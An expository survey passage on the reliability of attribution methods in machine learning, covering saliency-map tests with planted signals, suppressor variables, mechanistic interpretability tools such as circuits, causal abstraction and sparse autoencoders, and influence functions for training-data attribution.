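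They ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Attention to other words may have carried information about the articles, because the network's earlier layers mix information between words, but someone reading the attention weights would have had almost no chance of discovering that the network relied on the articles.

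### Maps that raise false alarms

A method that always highlighted watermarks would do well in these tests, so we also need to know what a method highlights when the network ignores the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate age groups.

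They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into the tagged class, and as normal if no planted signal moved more than 10%. They then compared heatmaps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a measure on which identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
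|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often highlighted it almost as strongly when the network didn't. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal networks' maps were closer to the ideal. Shah and colleagues' networks had a similar problem when their gradients highlighted a meaningless pattern.

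All the methods struggled when the planted signal was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. A correct attribution also can't highlight a tag in a picture that doesn't have one, so someone looking for an unknown problem needs to examine the right picture as well as use a good method.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. When nobody had warned them about planted signals, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median of 4 and the defective one a median of 3. People who saw only predictions gave both a median of 4. The maps may have made people more cautious, but people still did not reject the defective model. Its median was still 3 when people were warned.

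### Setting the weights by hand

Even when researchers plant a signal in the training data, they can't be sure that a trained network uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It classified every training picture correctly but used only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights of their test networks themselves instead of training them.

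Their main network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a dark grey background. It has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. The first part detects each colour and the rest counts its pixels, so the logit for red is the number of red pixels. Red pixels count towards the answer "red", pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and background pixels don't count either way. The designers settled what it means for part of the input to be absent, so the attribution is well defined in a way that it isn't for most networks.

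Zhang and colleagues scored how well each method found the relevant pixels, with 1 as a perfect score and 0.5 as a pass. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, which has red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. It failed with black, the usual default, because the background then differs from the baseline and can receive credit. Occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, also passed only with the true background colour. DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for networks, found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the picture into regions.

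They used the same network to check tests that judge attributions by inserting or deleting pixels. One test's ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with their true ranking. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may, the correlation fell to 0.02, because the inserted pixels created pictures unlike the ones the network was built for.

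### What carries over to an ordinary model

Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. One failure refutes the claim that a method works for any network, and this is all that Zhang and colleagues set out to show. Passing provides much less support because their network only counts pixels. Its logits therefore have none of the interactions that make shares hard to define, and unlike an ordinary network, it comes with a correct baseline.

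Even when an attribution method fails on a hand-set network, the cause may be rare in trained ones. The hand-set colour detector responds to a value of 127 but not to 126 or 128, and a trained network probably has few responses that sharp. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They looked for the same problems in VGG16, an ordinary image network, and found similar-looking heatmaps, but nobody knew the correct attributions for VGG16.

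Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers rehearse by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking whether their method finds it. This seems the best available use of planted answers, because the rehearsal can use the same architecture and much the same data as the real model. Passing it doesn't guarantee that the method will find a fainter feature. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, SHAP detected obvious watermarks better than faint ones, and people most need help with the faint ones. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests that put artificial lesions into brain scans or use texts balanced by gender, and argues that such tests should be a standard part of developing a method.

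### Scrambled weights and disagreeing methods

A simpler test, which works without knowing the right attribution, is to check whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on random labels, and looked at whether the heatmaps changed. A heatmap that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned. Some methods may mostly trace the picture, and Haufe and colleagues note that heatmaps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector.

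But heatmaps for a trained model and a random one can look alike and both be correct. For example, suppose a linear model reads a white digit on a black background, where black is 0 and white is 1. With black as the baseline, each pixel's attribution is its weight times its value, so every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are. The heatmap therefore traces the digit for both trained and random weights, and it is exactly right in both cases. A fair comparison has to include the sizes and signs of the attributions as well as the outline.

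Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. If a program calculated every attribution correctly and then reversed its sign, its heatmaps would change whenever the weights did, but they would still be wrong. The test is useful for catching methods that hardly depend on the model.

Methods also disagree with each other, which Krishna, Han and colleagues call the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper. This doesn't show that there is no fact about the attribution, as people sometimes infer. In AttributionLab, methods disagreed about a network whose designers had already settled the correct answer.

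Sometimes two methods disagree because they measure different things, and neither is wrong, as with leave-one-out and Shapley values for the product x₁·x₂. Agreement between methods doesn't show that an attribution is determinate. Shapley values and integrated gradients both split that product equally, but it may not contain two halves. To show that an attribution isn't determinate, we need to argue that nothing in the model determines the choices on which the methods differ, such as the baseline for 3x₁ + 2x₂.

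Disagreement between methods is still a practical problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that a company required to explain a decision can try several methods and report the result that makes it look best.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some inputs improve a model's predictions even though they carry no information about the target by themselves. Statisticians call these suppressor variables. Suppose a model estimates how much flour is in a bowl from the weight of the full bowl, x₁, and the weight of the empty bowl, x₂. The right formula is x₁ − x₂, so the model has to use x₂. But x₂ alone is useless for predicting the amount of flour if people choose their bowls without regard to how much flour they need.

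If the bowl is 5 ounces heavier than average and holds 1 ounce more flour than average, x₁ is 6 above its average and x₂ is 5 above. With the averages as the baseline, the attributions are 6 and −5. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent inputs from matching cases, don't avoid this. If the weights of flour and bowls are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, these values are 2 and −1.

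*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the general case for two inputs with correlated noise, only one of which carries information about the class. When the informative input has weight 1, the best classifier gives the other input a weight of −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the informative and uninformative inputs. In one of the paper's examples, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the uninformative input has a weight of −1.01, which is larger in absolute terms than the informative input's. Most of the methods the paper studies also attribute importance to the uninformative input. Tests that judge an attribution by removing inputs count it as important too, because the classifier predicts worse without it.

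Haufe and colleagues think this undermines most uses of attribution. They propose that an input should get a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people already assume this when they use attributions to look for the causes of a disease or to check a model against a doctor's knowledge. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A good model uses the patient's sex to subtract the normal level, so a clinician who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

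For linear models, one remedy is to report the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is zero for the empty bowl. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) seeks a remedy for non-linear models.

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor. If we lower only the number entered for the empty bowl by 1, the estimate of the flour rises by 1. *Scrutinizing XAI* itself distinguishes inputs related to the target (here only x₁) from inputs that influence the model (here both). But Haufe and colleagues question what "using" an input means when the output is statistically independent of it. For example, if someone pours the same flour into a heavier bowl, both readings rise and the estimate stays the same.

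These claims are compatible because one is about the number the model receives and the other is about the bowl. Janzing and colleagues drew the same distinction between an applicant's real income and the number in the income box. The clinician was wrong to treat an attribution as a finding about the disease, but the attribution could still describe the model correctly. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the sensor for the empty bowl failed needs the −5, and a report of zero would hide the risk.

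## Attribution to a model's internal parts

Shapley values can give half the credit for a program's output to an input the program never read, as they did for the maximum of x₁ and x₂. Reading the code would have prevented this, so perhaps looking inside a neural network can settle its attributions too.

A network has weights instead of lines of code to read, and for each input its neurons produce numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the weights and activations to try to work out how a network computes its outputs. They have to decide what counts as a part of the network before they can measure what each part contributed.

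### Choosing the parts

Neurons are the obvious parts to use for attribution, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something recognisable, such as medical advice. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the network's hidden state. A circuit is a set of neurons or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a task.

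Attributing an output to directions in a hidden state is a problem because the same state can be described using different sets of directions. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a logit is 3h₁ + h₂. At (1, 1) the two numbers contribute 3 and 1. If we let u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂, the logit is also 2u + v. At the same state u is 2 and v is 0, so the contributions are 4 and 0. If we adjust the earlier weights to produce u and v directly, we get a second network with the same output for every input. Training on outputs can't favour either network, although their internal attributions differ.

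Some architectures limit this freedom. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the numbers it receives generally changes the function. But the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, add their results to a shared hidden state, and little in that architecture makes the state's individual coordinates special.

Attribution to internal parts also requires a baseline. The contribution of 3 from h₁ is relative to h₁ = 0. If h₁ averages 0.8 on ordinary inputs and we use that average as the baseline, its contribution is only 0.6.

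### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A complete explanation has to state which simpler logic gates the network uses and where each one is.

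Researchers search for such explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first strategy, they delete parts of the network and keep any remainder that still computes XOR perfectly by itself. They then try to assign each remaining neuron a logic gate whose values are consistent with the neuron's activations.

The algorithm-first strategy starts with a recipe such as "A or B, but not both" and looks for neurons that hold the value of each step. To test whether some neurons hold "A or B", we run the network on one input and record their activations. We then run it on a second input, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If the neurons do hold "A or B", the output should match what the recipe gives when we swap the value of "A or B" in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match, and Méloux and colleagues required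 100%.

| Question | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits do so perfectly |
| Which gates does a circuit use? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms tested fit perfectly |
| Where are the algorithm's steps? | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms |

None of the four questions had a unique answer. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

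They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 working circuits in a small section at the end. Each of these, combined with everything before that section, forms a working circuit for the full task.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", and "A and B" if the cut-off is 0.75. Both interpretations are true, but a better description is that its activation is half the number of 1s. Similarly, in a circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in detail, one neuron's gate was "the first input implies the second" with a cut-off of 0.151, and could be "not the first input" with a cut-off of 0.397.

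For another XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas tested fitted. All four amount to "at least one, but not both", with a negation moved or a condition repeated. The two shortest use the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. Most people would call the four formulas one algorithm, but its location was still ambiguous because "A or B" could be in either of two neurons in the first hidden layer.

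The circuit counts have a similar weakness. Adding an idle connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. The test also deletes the rest of the network, and a circuit may behave differently when the network is intact. Two circuits can therefore each be sufficient for XOR without either being the circuit the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one. That seems right for explanations of where a computation happens, but for explanations of which algorithm the model uses, preferring shorter ones would at least remove formulas that state the same condition twice.

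### When the map does the work

The interchange test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, the description is correct if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as the matching change in the system. The steps may not correspond to single neurons, so researchers first pass the hidden state through an alignment map, a reversible function that gives it new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates between runs and convert back. The change from h₁ and h₂ to u and v is a simple alignment map.

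Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs must give different hidden states at every layer, each layer must be able to lead to every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The possible inputs must also be countable, as they are for text.

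A powerful enough map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden state, the map can identify the input, compute the value of each step in the algorithm, and put those values in the coordinates we plan to swap. After the swap, it can convert the result into a hidden state that makes the network give the required output. The swap can therefore succeed even if the algorithm is in the map and not in the network.

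Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Ann and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave the mango to", where the correct next word is "Ann". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the one that should come next. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted language models of several sizes perfectly, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

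For the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, this map fitted nearly perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's performance. In a different task, determining whether two pairs of vectors match, results with linear maps suggested that the relevant information became harder to manipulate in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

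Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores something non-linearly, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complex the map should be, and recommend judging case by case.

They may be conceding too much. If a map can compute the answer from the input by itself, its success isn't evidence that the network computes the answer. That is a reason to prefer simple maps, however networks store information. Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low. These checks can expose an empty explanation, but they don't guarantee a unique one, since the XOR network had many explanations even without an elaborate map.

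### Features that change with the seed

People can propose an algorithm for XOR, but they don't know in advance what features a language model uses. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find them automatically. The idea behind them is that a hidden state represents more features than it has coordinates, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and approximates each hidden state x as a sum of a few of them:

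x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j

Here z_j is the activity of feature j. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ_j|z_j|, where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Without the sparsity term, the activities wouldn't be unique. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also a multiple of the diagonal direction. If the dictionary contains all three directions, the sparsity term favours the diagonal. The term makes the division well-defined once the dictionary is fixed, but the dictionary can vary.

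In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and changed only the random seed. About 30% of the features were shared between seeds, so an attribution to a feature in one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another. This differs from the Rashomon effect because the language model stays the same and only the tool for describing it changes.

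One dictionary could still be right and the others mistaken. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together an average of 20 features from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of autoencoder to find those features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each data point, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7–9%.

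The TopK result shows that the data in the first setting were enough to identify the correct features, which the other autoencoders failed to find. Nobody knows whether the data are also enough for a real language model, and good reconstruction doesn't show that they are.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that each had a random component. One kept its dictionary of directions fixed at random values, another kept each direction close to a random starting point, and the third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. They ran these on language models including Gemma-2-2B and reported the following scores.

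| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling the baselines "random" is slightly misleading, because each one still learned something. In the version that stayed close to its starting point, a direction could have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random original. That leaves a component of length 0.6 free to point anywhere useful, which is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The comparison shows that these scores can't establish that the ordinary features belong to the model, though those features may still be meaningful.

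In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. Autoencoders still found apparently interpretable features in it. This is possible because a random network still gives different words different hidden states. A feature active on legal terms could correctly describe those states without being part of a learned computation. The result resembles that of the saliency maps, which traced a digit in both trained and random models.

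### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, also predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance. Presumably the activations retained enough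 information about the words for the probe to learn the distinction itself.

A simple safeguard is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and report only what goes beyond the result for the copy. In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues find that this removes some false discoveries from probing, but they call it a very low bar. Their main proposal is to treat an explanation as an unknown parameter θ that researchers estimate from a network's activations and outputs. A parameter is identifiable if different values always predict different observations:

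θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

where P_θ is the distribution of observations if θ is the true explanation. Methods such as probes and autoencoders then become estimators, and researchers can ask the usual statistical questions about them. They can check whether a method is right on average, how much its answers vary, and whether it settles on the truth as the data increase. They would also report a range of plausible explanations instead of a single one.

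This would help with autoencoders, where a researcher could report which features reappear across seeds. It would help less with the XOR network, because we already know all its weights and can test it on every pair of 0s and 1s. If 45,543 circuit interpretations fit those observations, more data of the same kind won't reduce the number. Researchers would have to narrow the explanations they consider or require them to match the activations more closely.

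The dead salmon paper also treats redundancy as a source of non-identifiability. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. In one study it describes, researchers disabled components they had identified as important, but the behaviour didn't change because other pathways took over. Researchers named this the hydra effect.

But redundancy doesn't always make the explanation uncertain. If two pathways are active and either would be enough, the correct report is that both are there and that disabling only one has no effect. The same thing happened with the maximum of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1), where each leave-one-out score is 0. We can know exactly how the pathways behave and still need a convention to divide the output between them.

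### Exact shares in a replacement model

One way to get clear shares is to build a substitute for the network in which the parts' contributions add up. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, takes this approach and introduced attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, and the number on each arrow is how much one feature contributed to another or to a logit.

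They replace some of the network's layers with a transcoder, which uses sparse features like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the original layers' output instead of reconstructing its own input. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the network's hidden states at their values for the prompt being studied. Each feature then affects later features only by adding to their inputs, before each later feature applies its own threshold. They add error terms to correct for the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the original layers.

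Suppose the features for "Texas" and "capital city" add 4 and 2 to a feature for saying "Austin", and an error term adds 1. The total input is 7, and the shares are exact because the step is linear. The baseline of zero isn't arbitrary within this model either, because zero means that a feature is inactive, and most features are inactive most of the time. The input is easy to divide into shares because the model's designers made it so, as with the linear regression at the start.

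It is unclear how well the replacement matches the original. The error terms guarantee the same output on the chosen prompt, so agreement there isn't evidence of a match. Without them, the largest replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Even a replacement with identical outputs could use a different mechanism, which was Rudin's objection to imitations. Because the method freezes the attention weights, the graph also doesn't explain why the network attended to one word and not another.

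Better evidence comes from changing the original network. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity from California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the idea that an intermediate step represented the state. It doesn't establish the exact number on each arrow, because many sets of numbers could produce the same change in the answer.

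Those numbers are well-defined for a given transcoder and prompt. They are well-defined for the original network only if a differently trained transcoder would give similar numbers, and the variation among autoencoders is a reason to doubt that it would. Training the concepts into the model itself would avoid the need for a replacement.

### Do networks contain their own explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the search has a definite target. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. A network that learns to handle new examples must have picked up structure in its training data, which its internal computations use. They call the ideal account of these computations the network's ur-explanation.

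A researcher's explanation is faithful, in this sense, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations there, over some stated range of inputs. Getting the outputs right isn't enough. For example, two programs may both sort a list correctly, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest item and the other by merging shorter sorted lists, but an account of the first would be unfaithful to the second.

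They also adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network mistake one thing for another by changing the activations. The probe on the random version of BERT showed only that some information was present. The swap from Texas to California is evidence that all three conditions are met.

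Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is an ur-explanation to find by adapting a well-known defence of scientific theories, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They first apply this reasoning to networks, which predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure didn't correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, it would be a miracle if it didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well-defined and unique.

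The first step is plausible, but it supports only the claim that structure exists, not that the structure has a unique description. The second step works only if incorrect explanations would probably fail. Thousands of explanations of the XOR network succeeded, so the success of any one of them is not surprising. Sutter and colleagues' maps succeeded even on random networks because the maps were trained to do so.

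Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a good reply to part of this. Calling a neuron with activations of 0, 0.5 and 1 an "or" gate ignores the difference between 0.5 and 1, and calling it an "and" gate ignores the difference between 0 and 0.5. Their standard would favour a description that matches the activations more closely, which is that the neuron's activation is half the number of 1s in its input. A stricter standard might eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations for the same reason.

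But if the match has to be exact, the only explanation certain to pass is the network's own arithmetic, which is unique but no easier to understand than the network. Any shorter explanation has to leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts, their purpose, and the precision they need. The definition also has to specify whether explanations may use new coordinates. If new coordinates are ruled out, an account in terms of u and v is unfaithful to the network that uses h₁ and h₂. Allowing them raises the problem that arose in Sutter and colleagues' work, which is deciding which changes of coordinates to permit.

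Pluralists about explanation think that several explanations of the same thing can be true at once. For example, an account of a network's overall strategy and an account of its individual neurons can both be right. Méloux and colleagues anticipate this reply in the XOR study. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it, so that differences in purpose or level of detail couldn't account for the disagreements.

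The pluralist can still answer that many of the XOR explanations conflict only because of how we phrase them. "This neuron is above 0.25 exactly when A or B is 1" and "this neuron is above 0.75 exactly when both are 1" can both be true. Two different circuits can also each be enough to compute XOR. These explanations conflict only if each is presented as the only description of how the network works. Interventions on the intact network can sometimes refute such a claim, for example by showing that a circuit has no effect on the output.

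This reply works better for explanations than for shares of credit. Two circuits can each be sufficient for an output, but they can't each have contributed all of it if the shares have to sum to 100%.

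## Attribution to training data

Leaving out a training example seems easier to define than leaving out an input. A network needs some value for every pixel, but a training program can run on 49,999 photographs as well as on 50,000. Suppose the developer of the photo app suspects that one mislabelled husky led it to call a neighbour's husky a wolf. She could delete that photograph, train the model again, and see how the loss on the neighbour's husky changes:

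effect of removing z = loss after training without z − loss after training with z

Leave-one-out retraining means training the model again without one example to see what changes. Testing every example this way takes a separate training run for each, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models. But the result would be a measured difference between two real models, apparently with no need to choose a baseline.

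### Several ways to train without an example

This definition leaves open the order of the training examples, which can change how much an example contributes. For instance, a model could be a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each training example. If the examples are 2 and then 4, the model goes to 1 and then to 2.5. Without the 2 it would finish at 2, so the 2 added 0.5. If the order is reversed, the model finishes at 2 with or without the 2, so the 2 added nothing.

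Deleting an example also leaves a gap in the schedule. In the original order, skipping the 2's step gives a final value of 2, so the 2 seems to have raised the result by 0.5. If the program always takes two steps and uses the 4 twice, it finishes at 3, and the 2 seems to have lowered the result by 0.5. Whatever fills the gap acts much like a baseline. One step hardly matters in a large dataset, but the effect of one example is also small, so the choice of what fills the gap can still change the attribution.

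Real training adds randomness, because the program usually draws the starting weights and the order of the examples from a random seed. Suppose that removing the mislabelled husky lowers the loss on the neighbour's husky by 0.01 on average, and that this loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 when only the seed changes. The difference in loss between one run with the photograph and one without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it has the wrong sign 44% of the time. The developer would need about 200 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the average difference to half the effect.

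### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without any retraining. They work in four steps:

1. Training minimises J(θ), the average loss over N examples, where θ stands for the model's weights. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero.
2. Subtracting ε·L(z, θ) from J makes example z count for less, where L is the loss on one example. Setting ε to 1/N removes z entirely.
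3. The gradient must also be zero at the new minimum. For small ε, this means that θ moves by about ε·H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimate:

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, has to fit 100 numbers that average 3, and its loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The minimum is at θ = 3, and H is 1. If one of the numbers is 13, its gradient is −10, so the formula predicts that removing it will move θ by −0.1, to 2.9. Retraining without it would give 2.899, the average of the other 99 numbers.

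The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. In the two-weight model where x₁ always equals x₂, any weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, so the loss is flat in one direction and H has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that a model's response to removing an example is then not unique. To make H invertible, programs add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping.

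Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. For each of several networks, they took the 40 training examples with the largest estimated influence on a test picture. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but 0.24 for ResNet-50. Without a penalty on large weights during training, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. Correlations were often higher on CIFAR-10 photographs, where ResNet-50 reached 0.46. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, they were below 0.15 for both test pictures.

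The retraining itself caused part of the problem. To save time, Basu and colleagues started from the finished model and trained it a little longer without the example. When they gave the ImageNet model the same extra training on all the data, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679. The extra training alone caused this drop, which could easily hide the effect of removing an example.

### The question influence functions answer

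Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Two are approximation errors, from treating the model's response as linear and from solving the equations inexactly. The other three accounted for most of the mismatch: the formula starts from the trained model instead of from scratch, damping keeps the weights close to their current values, and training stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

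Bae and colleagues then worked out which question the formula does answer. Let θˢ be the weights when training stopped. The formula approximates the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(ŷᵢ(θ), ŷᵢ(θˢ)) − (1/N)·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for training example i, and D measures how far that prediction has moved. For squared error, D is half the squared distance between the old and new predictions, regardless of the correct answer. Bae and colleagues' proximal Bregman response function describes how the finished model would change if we raised its loss on z while penalising changes to its weights and its predictions on the training data.

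The change in θ that answers Bae and colleagues' question can differ even in sign from the change produced by retraining. Suppose training on the 100 numbers started at 0 and stopped early, at 2.5. Deleting the 13 and training to the minimum raises θ to 2.9, mostly because training went on for longer. Without damping, the answer to Bae and colleagues' question is 2.39, and the influence formula gives 2.395, both below 2.5. A fresh run without the 13 that stopped after the same number of steps would reach 2.42, so most of the disagreement here comes from unequal training time.

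In their tests on handwritten digits, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from each network's training data. The table shows how well the formula's estimates correlated with three measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Further training of the finished model | Bae and colleagues' question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
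| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because Bae and colleagues constructed the question so that the formula would be its first-order approximation. For three of the five networks, the correlation between rankings was lower than the figure in the table, and for LeNet it was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues argue that the question is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, which seems right, since a person can check each candidate. But some later work, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), compares its estimates with the answers to this question instead of with the results of retraining. A good score on that test doesn't show whether deleting a photograph would fix the app developer's model.

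### Fixing the seed

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) want to know how one particular model would have turned out with different data. If two runs on the same data give different models, the data can't explain the difference, so they fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness. The loss on a test case is then a deterministic function f(w), where wᵢ is how much example i counts in training (1 if included and 0 if removed).

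MAGIC calculates the derivative of f with respect to every wᵢ by working backwards through the whole training run. Storing the model after every step would take too much memory, so it saves occasional checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. It predicts what the loss would be without certain examples by subtracting their derivatives from the original loss.

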